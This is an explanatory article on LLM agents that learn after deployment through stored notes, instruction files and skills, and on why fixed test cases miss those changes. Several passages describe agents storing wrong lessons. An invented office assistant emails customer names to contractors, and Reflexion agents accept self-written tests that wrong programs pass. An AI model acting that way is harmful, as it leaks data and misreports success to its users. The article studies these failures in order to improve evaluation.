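# LLM agents that improve after deployment without code or model updates, and how to test them against under-specified goals

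## LLM agents, under-specified goals and change after deployment

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, in a loop. The model plans, calls tools such as file search or email, and reads the results, often over dozens of steps, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Companies use LLM agents to write software, draft legal documents and sort through server logs.

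LLM agents are hard to test because they accept goals that leave part of what the user wants unstated, and because some of them keep changing after release. Those agents save notes, instructions and procedures from past work and reuse them, while the model and the developers' code stay the same. Xia, Lu and colleagues at Data61, the digital research arm of the Australian science agency CSIRO, addressed both problems together in the November 2024 paper *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*. After reviewing 134 academic sources and 27 tools and frameworks, they argued that test cases written before release cannot keep up with such a system.

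### The parts of an agent

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the model as a learned function that maps a context (text, sometimes images or video) to an output. Training sets the numbers inside that function, called weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so a model on its own carries nothing over from one call to the next. Any information the model needs about the current task has to be in the context.

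The harness is the software around the model that turns single calls into a working process. It assembles the context, runs the tools, returns the results, stores state, and controls when to check the work, how to recover from a failed step and when to stop. When an agent "sends an email", the model produces text that requests the email tool, and the harness sends the email. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the term came into use only recently, for instance in OpenAI's writing about its coding agent Codex, and presents its own account as a synthesis of current systems, not a fixed definition.

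Whether an agent's memory is part of its harness is still unsettled. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for agents that change themselves, includes prompts, memories, skills, tools and runtime settings in the harness. For questions about change after release, it is clearer to separate the software that developers write from the material that builds up through use. This material is the agent's persistent state, meaning the notes, instructions and skills it keeps from one task to the next. A skill is a stored procedure for a recurring kind of job.

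Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's documentation, it carries information between sessions through instruction files that people write and through "auto memory", notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. Auto memory is on by default in local sessions. At the start of each conversation, the harness loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes, and the model can open the longer notes when a task calls for them. The model reads all of this as plain text in its context, which influences what the agent does but does not strictly control it. To block an action entirely, a user has to set up a separate mechanism in the harness.

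### A request with gaps in it

In an invented example, a regional sales manager asks an office assistant, an LLM agent with access to the company's files and email, to "send the monthly sales summary to the team". She has in mind one page with September's sales by region, using the figures that the finance department has closed, not those on the live dashboard. The page should go by email to the nine people in her regional team and contain no customer names, because two of the nine are outside contractors. The assistant takes the dashboard figures, adds a table of the largest customers and emails the result to the whole sales department.

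The reference goal is the complete version of the request she had in mind, and an evaluator scores the result against it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a benchmark of 48 agent tasks, write it as a triple, σ* = (g*, c*, k*). The goal proper, g*, covers the final state and the deliverables. The context, c*, covers the people, inputs and operating details needed to produce the result. The constraints, k*, cover permitted actions, approvals and things to leave untouched. In the example, the one-page layout by region belongs to the goal, the closed figures and the nine recipients to the context, and the ban on customer names to the constraints. A goal is under-specified when the request omits any of this or leaves it open to several readings.

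Huang and colleagues give each task six incomplete versions and score all of them against the same reference goal, including restrictions the agent never saw. This matches the user's position, though it looks harsh on the agent. A customer list emailed to a contractor does the same damage whether or not anyone told the agent not to send it.

The invented request is not unusual. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give "Send the report to the team" as a typical case in *LHAW*, a method from the company Scale AI for removing information from tasks in a controlled way. The request leaves out which team is meant and whether to use email or chat. The researchers based their categories on where agents failed across 33 simulated workplace tasks. There are four because they list inputs such as data sources separately from context.

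Missing and ambiguous information are different gaps. "The team" is ambiguous because it could mean the nine people or the department. The source of the figures is missing, since nothing in the sentence indicates that there are two sets of numbers. Huang and colleagues call both gaps underspecification, while Pu and colleagues and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) use the word only for missing information and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. The broad sense is more useful for testing, because either gap can lead an agent to send the wrong page to the wrong people.

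The distinction between ambiguous and missing information still affects whether an agent notices that it should ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues that ambiguity tends to be easier to notice because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas a model can fill in missing information with an assumed value and answer confidently. That is plausible, but Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents into confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the information entirely sometimes made the gap visible. Both are probably right, depending on whether the request still looks complete. If the age range is removed from a request for all users between 18 and 34, the result is a valid request for all users. Pu and colleagues exclude such cases from their benchmark because they count as new tasks. In an office nobody filters them out, and the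 error can be detected only by comparing the result with the reference goal.

Whether a request has a gap also depends on what the agent already knows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a query as underspecified when the request and the available context together do not settle which actions the user intends. The same words can therefore be underspecified in one setting and well specified in another. For example, the manager's request has one fewer gap if the assistant has a note on file about who "the team" is.

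### What "without code or model updates" means

Such notes let an agent improve without code or model updates. Strictly, this means that the weights don't change after training and the developers ship no new version of the harness, but everything in the persistent state can still change.

Suppose the manager replies, "Use finance's closed figures, and send it only to my regional team." The assistant sends a corrected page and stores the lesson "Monthly sales summary: use finance's closed figures; send to the regional sales team only." Such a change to the persistent state is an update. The agent doesn't have to be the one that writes it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes and reorganises the agents' memory between sessions. The customer chooses whether the changes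 take effect automatically or wait for review.

Unlike a sentence in a notes file, a skill may contain code. Agent Skills' *Specification*, a published format for packaging skills, defines a skill as a folder with one required file of instructions and an optional directory of executable scripts. Engineers at Anthropic point out that code in a skill can serve both as a tool to run and as documentation to read. If the assistant saved a script after a few months that fetches the closed figures and lays out the page, the company would have a program running on its sales data that no developer wrote. "Without code updates" would then still describe the vendor's repository, but not the software running in the office.

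Other systems stretch the phrase further:

- *PACE* (2026) keeps a small language model frozen and revises both its prompts and the control logic around it.
- *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) lists control code among the things that such agents update.
- Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, include a coding agent, SICA, that edits its own code and tools.
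- *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) describes a configuration of a system called Adaptive Auto-Harness in which prompts, skills and memory may evolve while changes to the list of available tools are off.

In that last case, a setting determines what may change and what may not. Who makes the change is a more reliable distinction. Gao and colleagues base their definition on it and call it the locus of autonomy. In a traditional pipeline, engineers choose the data and schedule the updates, while a self-evolving agent does much of this itself. In the redevelopment pipeline, developers change the code, prompts or model, run their tests and release a new version. The assistant's new note goes through none of those steps unless somebody has built a check for it.

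### Within a task, across tasks, and retraining

If the dashboard returns an error and the assistant tries another source, it has adapted, but the adaptation ends with the task, so it is not an update. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, place most early "reflection" methods in this category because they used feedback to refine the agent's behaviour within one task or over repeated attempts at it, and generally kept nothing for the next task. Gao and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if the change has a persistent effect on its behaviour. When the assistant resends the September page with the right figures, it is following an instruction, but if it uses finance's figures in October without a reminder, it is drawing on something it kept.

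The conventional way to teach a model new tasks is retraining, which changes its weights through gradient updates, small numerical adjustments that a training algorithm computes from data. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* points out that updating persistent state takes fewer resources and has an immediate effect. That speed is much of the attraction, but it also leaves little time for anyone to review the change.

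Files also last from task to task, though they are not lessons. The September page is still in the shared folder in October, and the assistant may copy its layout. *EvoLink-Bench* separates such workspace changes from the agent's declared learning state and runs agents under three conditions. "Reset" wipes both, "frozen" preserves both but disables updates, and "evolving" preserves both and allows updates if the agent can make them. Without the frozen condition, an evaluator could easily attribute an improvement to learning when it came from an old file.

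### The agent as a formula

Lin and colleagues put the whole arrangement into one line. Without their indices for methods and task sequences, and leaving out a term for randomness, it is:

m_t = U(m_{t-1}, trace_t)

Here m_t is the persistent state after task t. The trace records the run's actions and tool calls, their results, the output, and any feedback the agent received. U is the update rule that turns the old state and the new trace into the new state. The model does not appear because it does not change. It uses m_{t-1} when working on task t.

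For the office assistant, m_0 is empty. The trace of the September task contains the dashboard query, the email to the department and the manager's correction. U turns these into m_1, the stored lesson about figures and recipients. The assistant then runs the October task with m_1, and U combines m_1 with the new trace to produce m_2. Thus m_2 = U(U(m_0, trace_1), trace_2), where trace_2 itself depends on m_1 because the lesson affected the October run. Each state therefore depends on everything before it, and the order of the tasks can matter as well as their content.

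Because of the omitted random term, the same state and the same trace can yield different notes on different occasions. Two customers with the same release of the assistant and the same history of corrections may therefore end up with assistants that behave differently. Users and testers can no longer tell from the version number exactly which system is running. Lin and colleagues conclude that evaluations should examine the evolving process (the sequence of states, the fixed model and the update rule) rather than a single final agent.

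The formula assumes that U doesn't change. That is a fair description of an agent that writes notes and skills, but it may not be for one that edits its own code, since the edits could change the part that writes the updates. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues use a more general form, in which the update function takes in the whole agent system, including its control flow and tools, and returns a new one.

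### Why the two problems belong together

In September the assistant learned only from the manager's correction, which was as incomplete as her original request. She corrected the figures and the recipients but didn't mention the customer table, either because she didn't notice it or because she didn't think to. So m_1 contains nothing about customer names, and in October the two contractors may well receive them in an email that otherwise follows her instructions exactly. She is also less likely to check that email, because the assistant now seems to know what she wants.

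An agent can also apply a lesson too broadly. If the assistant had stored "'the team' means the regional sales team", the note would be right for the sales summary but wrong for the holiday rota, which she sends to the whole department. Her correction doesn't determine which of the two notes is better. An evaluator could compare the stored lesson with a fully specified goal, but when the goal is under-specified, the agent's only evidence about the missing part is feedback from the user who left it out. A test that relies on the same feedback will miss the same things.

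## How an agent changes itself through notes, instructions and skills

An agent learns from use in a loop. It runs a task, receives feedback, reflects on the trace, writes an update to its persistent state and retrieves that update in a later task. Each step uses the output of the one before, so even careful reflection on false feedback produces a false lesson. A good lesson doesn't help if the agent fails to retrieve it when it's needed.

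### One update, step by step

In October the sales manager again asks the office assistant to "send the monthly sales summary to the team". The harness puts her request into the context together with the note from September:

> Monthly sales summary: use finance's closed figures; send to the regional sales team only.

The run produces a page and a trace. The figures and the nine recipients are correct, but the page still has the table of the largest customers. When the assistant later reflects on the run, it can use only what its actions and tools left in the trace. The trace contains the nine email addresses but doesn't show that two of them belong to contractors, because the assistant never looked them up.

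This time the manager notices the table and replies, "Please take the customers out, two people on this list are contractors." This feedback is unusually good because it includes the reason. More often an agent gets an error message, a test result, a score from an LLM judge or silence, and any of these can mislead it. If a colleague who hadn't opened the attachment had replied "Great, thanks" first, an assistant that counts thanks as success would have stored the customer table as part of a proven layout.

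Reflection takes the trace and the feedback and produces a candidate lesson. The manager's reply is compatible with several:

- "Keep the summary short" misses the reason for the correction, so the assistant might drop the wrong table.
- "Never email customer names" is too broad and would stop the assistant from sending an account manager the client list he asked for.
- "Leave customer names out of the sales summary while contractors receive it" fits her reply best, though it is still a guess about what she would want once the contractors have gone.

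The assistant then has to turn the lesson into stored text. It can add a new entry, edit the old one or rewrite the whole file. Adding leaves two entries about the same email, which may come to contradict each other, while rewriting may lose the line about recipients. Here the assistant edits the old entry:

> For the monthly sales summary, use finance's closed figures and send it only to the regional sales team. Leave out customer names, because the list includes outside contractors. Source: manager's reply to the October email.

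In November the harness loads this text at the start of the run, and the assistant skips the customer database query whose result it pasted into the page in October. Nothing else about the run needs to change. But if the assistant has to search for its notes and the manager instead asks it to "get the regional numbers out to everyone", the search may not find the lesson filed under "monthly sales summary". In that case, the assistant includes the customer table again.

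Entries also go out of date. Finance may move the closed figures by spring, but the note will still look correct. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The "because" and "Source" in the assistant's note offer some protection, since a person or a model can later check whether the reason still holds. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that links each memory to the agent and session it came from.

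### Notes and lessons

Shinn, Cassano and colleagues built an early version of this loop in *Reflexion* (2023). After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short paragraph on what had gone wrong. The harness added it to the context for the next attempt, keeping no more than about three of these paragraphs at a time. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as finding and moving an object, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve rounds, about 22 percentage points more than a comparable agent that retried without reflecting.

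Their programming experiments show how false feedback can hurt an agent's performance. The agent wrote its own unit tests, small programs that check a solution, and treated a pass as success. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, it solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, another Python set, it solved 77%, below GPT-4's 80%. The researchers attributed the lower MBPP result to the tests, which wrong programs passed at a rate of 16.3%, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Once its tests pass, the agent stops looking for mistakes.

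Reflexion agents applied their lessons to further attempts at the same task. Under Lin and colleagues' distinction, this is adaptation within a task. An office assistant with only this ability would start each month with no lessons from earlier months.

*ReasoningBank* (2025), by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, describes an agent that carries lessons from one task to the next. After each task, an LLM judge decides whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct result. The model then extracts a few memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. It draws strategies from successful runs and warnings from failed ones. When a new task arrives, the harness numerically compares its wording with the stored items and adds the closest match to the context.

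The main test was WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 40.5% without memory to 48.8% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. The gains are moderate, but the agent achieved them without anyone supplying correct answers, which makes the test closer to office conditions than most.

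Two smaller experiments on the shopping tasks tested retrieval and reflection. The agent scored 49.7% when it retrieved one past experience and 44.4% when it retrieved four, so adding more memory to the context did not help. Keeping only the lessons from successful runs, and leaving out those from failed runs, lowered the score from 49.7% to 46.5%.

### Instructions

An agent retrieves a note only when a task needs it, whereas an instruction document goes into the context every time. The agent therefore can't miss the document in a search, but any error in it affects every task.

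In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues let a model maintain one such document itself. In the basic version, the model answers a question with the cheatsheet in its context. A second call to the model, the curator, then reads the question and answer and writes a new version of the cheatsheet. The curator doesn't see the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself which methods are worth keeping.

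Adding a cheatsheet raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 23% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. With only 30 problems, that is about eight more correct answers. GPT-4o went from about 10% to 99% on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Early on, GPT-4o found that a short Python program could search through the combinations, stored the program and used it from then on. This result is close to the best case for learning from experience, because the same program solves every puzzle in the game, and few office tasks repeat so exactly.

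Rewriting the whole document can erase what the agent has learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method called ACE, describes an agent whose model rewrote its full context after each task. After 60 steps the context had grown to 18,282 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the context to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no accumulated context. The paper calls this context collapse. In the office assistant's case, a single rewrite would replace a year of corrections with "send accurate summaries to the right people".

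ACE avoids the full rewrite by dividing the work among three roles, all played by language models:

1. The generator attempts the task with the current instructions and leaves a trace.
2. The reflector reads the trace and any feedback, and works out what helped, what failed and why.
3. The curator turns these findings into a few short entries to add or change.

Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it helped and how often it did harm. Ordinary code, not a model, merges new entries into the document, and a separate step removes near-duplicates. The curator never has to reproduce the existing document, so it can't accidentally lose content by summarising it. The assistant's October edit likewise changed one entry and left the others alone.

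Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email and payments. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent averaged 42.4% without learned instructions, 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 59.5% with ACE, learning as it went. AppWorld provides dependable feedback because the agent's code either runs or produces an error. On FiNER, a task of labelling items in financial reports, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it received the correct answers as feedback, but lowered it to 67.3% when it didn't. Small, careful edits protect lessons the agent already has, but they can't make up for feedback that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

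### Skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues showed in *Voyager* (2023) how an agent could build up a library of working programs. The agent used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 proposed a goal, wrote code to reach it, ran the code in the game and revised it using error messages and the state of the game. A second instance of GPT-4 checked whether the agent had reached the goal. The harness stored the program only if it had, under a description of what the program did, and later programs could call it.

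Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents, including one based on Reflexion. Removing the check before storage cut the number of items by 73%. In another test, Voyager started in a new world with an empty inventory and unfamiliar goals, such as making a diamond pickaxe. It could reach these goals without the skill library, but needed more rounds. That comparison is a better guide to what the stored skills contributed than the factor of 3.3, which also reflects how Voyager chose its goals and checked its work.

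In Minecraft, an agent can check the game to see whether a pickaxe exists. But a script that lays out a sales page can run without an error and still show contractors customer names that they shouldn't see. An agent that stores every program that runs without an error would store this script too.

*Trace2Skill* (2026) starts from the premise that an agent which updates a skill after every run tends to fill it with lessons that fit only that run. The method therefore first collects a varied pool of traces. Several sub-agents, which are copies of the model with separate contexts, then analyse the traces in parallel and propose lessons. A merging stage looks for recurring patterns, resolves contradictions and combines the lessons into one skill folder. The method can extend a skill that people wrote or create a new one.

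In tests on spreadsheets, mathematics and questions about images, the resulting skills beat strong baselines, including Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill. They also worked for models other than the one that had produced the traces. The largest gain was on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables, where a skill that Qwen3.5-35B developed from its own runs raised the score of the larger Qwen3.5-122B by 57.65 percentage points. A jump of that size suggests that the larger model had been failing for some recurring, fixable reason, and it is a poor guide to the gains to expect elsewhere.

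Collecting traces before learning from them suits a company that runs thousands of similar jobs. The monthly sales summary produces twelve traces a year, so the assistant practically has to learn from single cases, which makes a wrong lesson more likely.

### Review between sessions

Agents that write notes during a task have to decide what to keep before they know what comes next. Reviewing past sessions later makes this easier, because more of the outcome is known. Researchers at the company Letta and at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a general form of this idea called "sleep-time compute", in which a model uses the idle time between interactions to reorganise information it already has. Anthropic's version for agents is called "dreaming".

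Anthropic's hosted agent service has a feature called "Dreaming", a background job that reads an existing memory store and, if the customer wishes, up to 100 past sessions (The Decoder, *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*). It removes duplicates and outdated entries and writes a new, reorganised store, leaving the original intact. The job can also draw on the work of several agents. This lets it find preferences shared across a team, which an agent looking only at its own sessions would miss (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

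In a dreaming run at the end of the quarter, the office assistant might find that it had stored the instruction about closed figures three times, under the summary, the forecast and the board report. Merging these into one entry would be convenient, but it would also turn three separate corrections into a general rule. If the manager then wanted live figures for the forecast, the one entry covering everything would be wrong.

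Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), which the company's engineering team published on 6 November, tests dreaming and ordinary note-taking. The study uses "memory" to mean nearly the same as persistent state. It excludes compaction, in which a model summarises an old conversation to continue it in a fresh context.

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the study's four layers of memory. Transcripts hold the original record, notes hold what the agent judged important, wikis link material by topic, and a short text enters the context at the start of every session. Dreaming corrects and rearranges material across these layers. Park warns against combining the study's results into one ranking of memory methods, because the models, data and scoring differ between experiments. The results also come from a vendor testing its own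 models.

### Learning to answer database questions

The experiment that best isolates the effect of memory uses Continual Learning Bench 1.0, or CL-Bench. Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it is shown the correct answer and may write to a memory directory. The next question starts in a fresh session, and only the directory carries over.

According to Park, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it. Both gains are a little under 0.19. The older Opus 5 scored lower without memory, at 0.564, but nearly matched the two newer models when all three could take notes.

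Each comparison uses the same model with and without memory, so general differences in ability can't explain the gains. But the setting is favorable, because Claude finds out the right answer after every question, which the manager's assistant almost never does. The FiNER result for ACE is a reason not to assume that these models would do as well without such reliable feedback.

*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 (Synced), describes what the models wrote in the directory. To benefit fully, a model has to record a failure, propose an explanation, test it and turn the result into a rule for later questions. Sonnet 4.6 stopped after proposing explanations and left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. After grading, Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed and wrote corrections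 for the others. Opus 5 was the first to complete all four steps. Most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, earlier answers and warnings about traps.

Agents can also fail to read the notes they have saved. Sonnet 4.6 read its memory before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without being told to. When told to read its files first and to test its explanations explicitly, Sonnet 4.6 almost doubled its score. An extra instruction can therefore help an older model considerably.

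More detailed rules could do harm. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 showed a clear gain when told only that they had a memory folder, but both lost most of that gain when told to record only failures. This is consistent with *ReasoningBank*, where recording failures helped as an addition to recording successes. An agent that records only its failures has a list of things to avoid but no record of the method that worked.

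### Ten files and 413 files

The Pokémon Red experiment attracted more press attention. In this game, the player crosses a large map and wins badges, which measure progress. Each model received a memory folder it could read and change.

After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and written 413 files in 225 folders, with separate files for battles, items and characters. Fable 5 had won four badges and had ten files. *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a report from the Hungarian news site Qubit, says Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters of text and Fable 5 about 43,000.

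Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The state of the game changes constantly, so detailed records soon go out of date and take more and more effort to maintain. Synced describes how Sonnet 3.7 started its fourth "main" memory folder, then over the next 17 steps created six files, deleted nine and didn't move in the game. Fable 5 left out anything it could read off the screen, such as its money or position, and kept plans, routes and rules that it would otherwise have lost.

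But the comparison can't show that fewer notes lead to more badges. Sonnet 3.7 came out in early 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, and a newer model would probably play better with or without notes. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, adds that Anthropic compared one game per model, which is too few to separate skill from luck. To isolate the effect of note-taking, the researchers would have had to run one model several times with each style of memory. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game, but the same limits apply to its result.

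A short memory can also contain doubtful lessons. After failing seven times in a row to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then stored a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success after seven failures is weak evidence that the timing mattered. The rule probably does little harm in a game, but an office assistant that reasoned the same way could wrongly conclude that the finance system only works when it sends every query twice.

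### Correcting a wrong note

A second Pokémon experiment is more useful because the researchers changed the notes and left the game the same. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier route. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where Pokémon recover, as its landmark, but had noted that the center was east of the mountain when it was west of it.

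With this note in memory, Claude left the building, recorded Mt. Moon as finished and walked off the ledge. The navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had gone too far west and kept the wrong note despite the evidence against it. It fell back to the earlier route three times, then retreated to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City.

The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder. Claude compared the notes with the session transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected note, it went straight back to the mountain and, Qubit reports, reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps. The accounts describe only one run with each version of the note, so they don't show how often dreaming catches such errors. They are good evidence that one wrong line of text can keep an otherwise capable agent stuck.

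The correction worked because the transcript contained the right answer. If the office assistant had mistakenly noted "send to the sales department", dreaming could have fixed the note in the same way, by comparing it with the manager's September email. Dreaming could not have discovered the rule about customer names, because the manager did not mention it until October.

### Wikis, and a change to the way updates are written

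Dreaming can also build a whole wiki. In another Anthropic experiment, Opus 5 agents worked through about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company Anthropic bought in May, and wrote a wiki about them. Each session continued from the last, adding pages, merging duplicates and checking claims against the files. The researchers scored Claude's answers to 25 questions against a list of criteria. Using only the wiki, Claude met 13% of the criteria with a version built over two sessions and 48% with one built over 128.

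That is a large improvement, but ordinary search over the files did better, at 53%. Search and wiki together did best, at 61%, and also saved around 20,000 tokens per question. Building the wiki took 128 sessions, however, so it saves tokens overall only if people ask many questions about the same files.

The benefit also depended on the kind of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which required information from several files, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On a task where most answers were each in a single document, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case, Claude turned ten documents totaling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki, so it had not condensed them.

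Material that the harness loads at the start of every session needs the strictest selection. Claude doesn't have to search for it, or even know that there is something to search for, but it takes up context each time, and any wrong line is loaded for every task. Synced also cites a warning in the Claude Code documentation that models follow long instruction files less reliably. Much of dreaming at this level is therefore moving details into other files and leaving links to them.

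The last experiment changed how the agents write updates. Claude had to prepare a legal brief on a simulated company purchase from a set of contracts. While building the wiki, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's work. The resulting brief covered 41 of the 57 facts on the scoring list (72%). The researchers then had Claude reflect on the failures, propose changes to the instructions for building the wiki, and build it again. Under the revised instructions, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. Coverage rose, but the gain may be smaller on other purchases because it was measured on the same one that exposed the failures.

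In the formula m_t = U(m_{t-1}, trace_t), the instructions for building the wiki are part of the update rule U, so Claude had proposed a new version of that rule. It only had to change a few sentences of those instructions, with no edits to the code, weights or harness.

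## Why fixed test cases and release pipelines miss these changes

A fixed test case gives a program a set input and compares the output with an expected result. Developers run these tests before each release and ship the new version only if it passes. For the office assistant, one test might set up a folder with September's figures, submit the manager's request and check the resulting email. This test could pass on every version while the copy in the manager's office emails the wrong people because of a note that the test never loaded.

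### What test-driven and behaviour-driven development assume

In test-driven development, a programmer first writes a small test that fails, then writes just enough code to make it pass, tidies the code and moves on to the next test. Behaviour-driven development starts from behaviour that users care about. Developers, testers and business staff agree on scenarios in plain language, and a tool runs the scenarios as tests. One for the office assistant might read:

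> Given that finance has closed September's figures, when the manager asks for the monthly sales summary, then the nine members of her regional team receive one page without customer names.

Both methods need someone who can describe the right result in advance. In September, nobody would have added the last three words of this scenario, because the manager hadn't yet mentioned the contractors. Both methods also work best when a program gives the same result every time and doesn't change between the test and its later use in the office. An agent that varies from run to run and rewrites its own notes meets neither condition.

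Xia and colleagues give five reasons not to rely on either method for LLM agents. The tests fix the requirements when they are written, but an agent's users reveal and revise their requirements as they use it. Each test passes or fails, but an agent may be only partly right, with the correct figures and the wrong recipients. Testing stops at release. The tests cover only behaviour that developers foresaw, while an agent can combine its tools in ways nobody planned. Some qualities, such as whether a summary is clear to its readers, don't fit into an assertion, the line in a test that compares the actual result with the expected one.

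The objections about requirements and release are a little unfair, because teams that practise test-driven development rewrite their tests all the time, and many monitor their software in use. But a person still has to notice that a requirement has changed before writing a test for it, and an agent may act on its own version of the requirement long before then. The objection about qualities is part of a wider problem, the lack of a test oracle, which also affects agents that never learn.

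These objections rest on the researchers' literature review. Of its 134 academic sources, 125 evaluated agents before deployment, three after deployment and six continuously. All but three relied on predefined test cases. Continuous evaluation was more common in industry, where 11 of the 27 tools and frameworks used it. The researchers ran their search in June 2024, so these counts are a dated guide to current methods. The counts also cover only evaluation approaches, so they can't show how many failures fixed tests miss.

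### Twenty passes in a row

A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the same request can lead to different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much these choices vary. Developers can switch to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, but *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that results can still vary with how the server groups requests from different users (batching). The agent's tools also read data that changes. A different tool call early in a run can change the rest of the run.

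A single pass is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that the assistant fails a given test with probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance of 20 passes in 20 runs is (1 − p)^20. The usual upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% one-sided confidence, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So twenty passes out of twenty still allow a failure rate of up to 13.9%. By the same calculation, the bound is 95% after a single pass, and it takes 299 runs without a failure to get it below 1%. A suite that runs each test once can show that the agent can do a task, but not that it does so reliably.

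Pass@k and pass^k both summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each run succeeds with probability s, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k = s^k. With s = 90%, pass@3 is 99.9% and pass^3 is 72.9%.

Pass@k suits a programmer who asks for three drafts and keeps whichever one works. The sales manager needs pass^k, because each month's email goes straight to nine people and she doesn't choose among drafts. If each email has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance of a full year without a mistake is 28%.

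*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all k attempts, for agents that serve simulated customers under a company's rules. The evaluator compares the database at the end of each conversation with the correct final state. In the 2025 conference version, GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail part was below 25%. GPT-4o is now an old model and its scores matter little, but an average success rate still doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and an agent that solves every task half the time both average 50%, but the first has a pass^8 of 50% and the second has a pass^8 of 0.4%.

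Running a test more times doesn't help if its expected result is wrong. HAL, a Princeton project that publishes agent leaderboards, warns on its *Benchmark* page for the original airline part of τ-bench that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Even people who try to write complete tasks with one right answer often leave gaps.

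Randomness also makes it harder to tell whether an agent has got worse. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a method of regression testing (checking that what used to work still does), opens with an agent that sorts customer support tickets. On Monday it routes 93% correctly. By Wednesday the model's provider has replaced the model without notice, accuracy has fallen to 71%, and no test has failed. The paper calls this the daily reality of engineering teams but names no company, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

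By a standard approximation, detecting this drop four times out of five, with a 5% false alarm rate, would take about 35 runs before the change and 35 after it. If accuracy had slipped only from 93% to 90%, the test would need more than 1,000 runs on each side. Every run requires model calls, so developers are likely to find large regressions and miss small ones.

### Ten notes and 1,024 possible states

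For ordinary software, it is good practice to start each test from a clean state so that one test can't affect the next. For the office assistant, this means emptying the persistent state before every test, so the tests run on a version that the manager stopped using once the assistant stored its first lesson. A pass applies only to the model and harness with state m_0, but in October the manager was using them with m_1.

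Suppose the assistant could have written any combination of ten notes. That gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, and running one test case 20 times in each would take 20,480 runs. If each note could also be worded in three ways, there would be 4^10 states, or just over a million.

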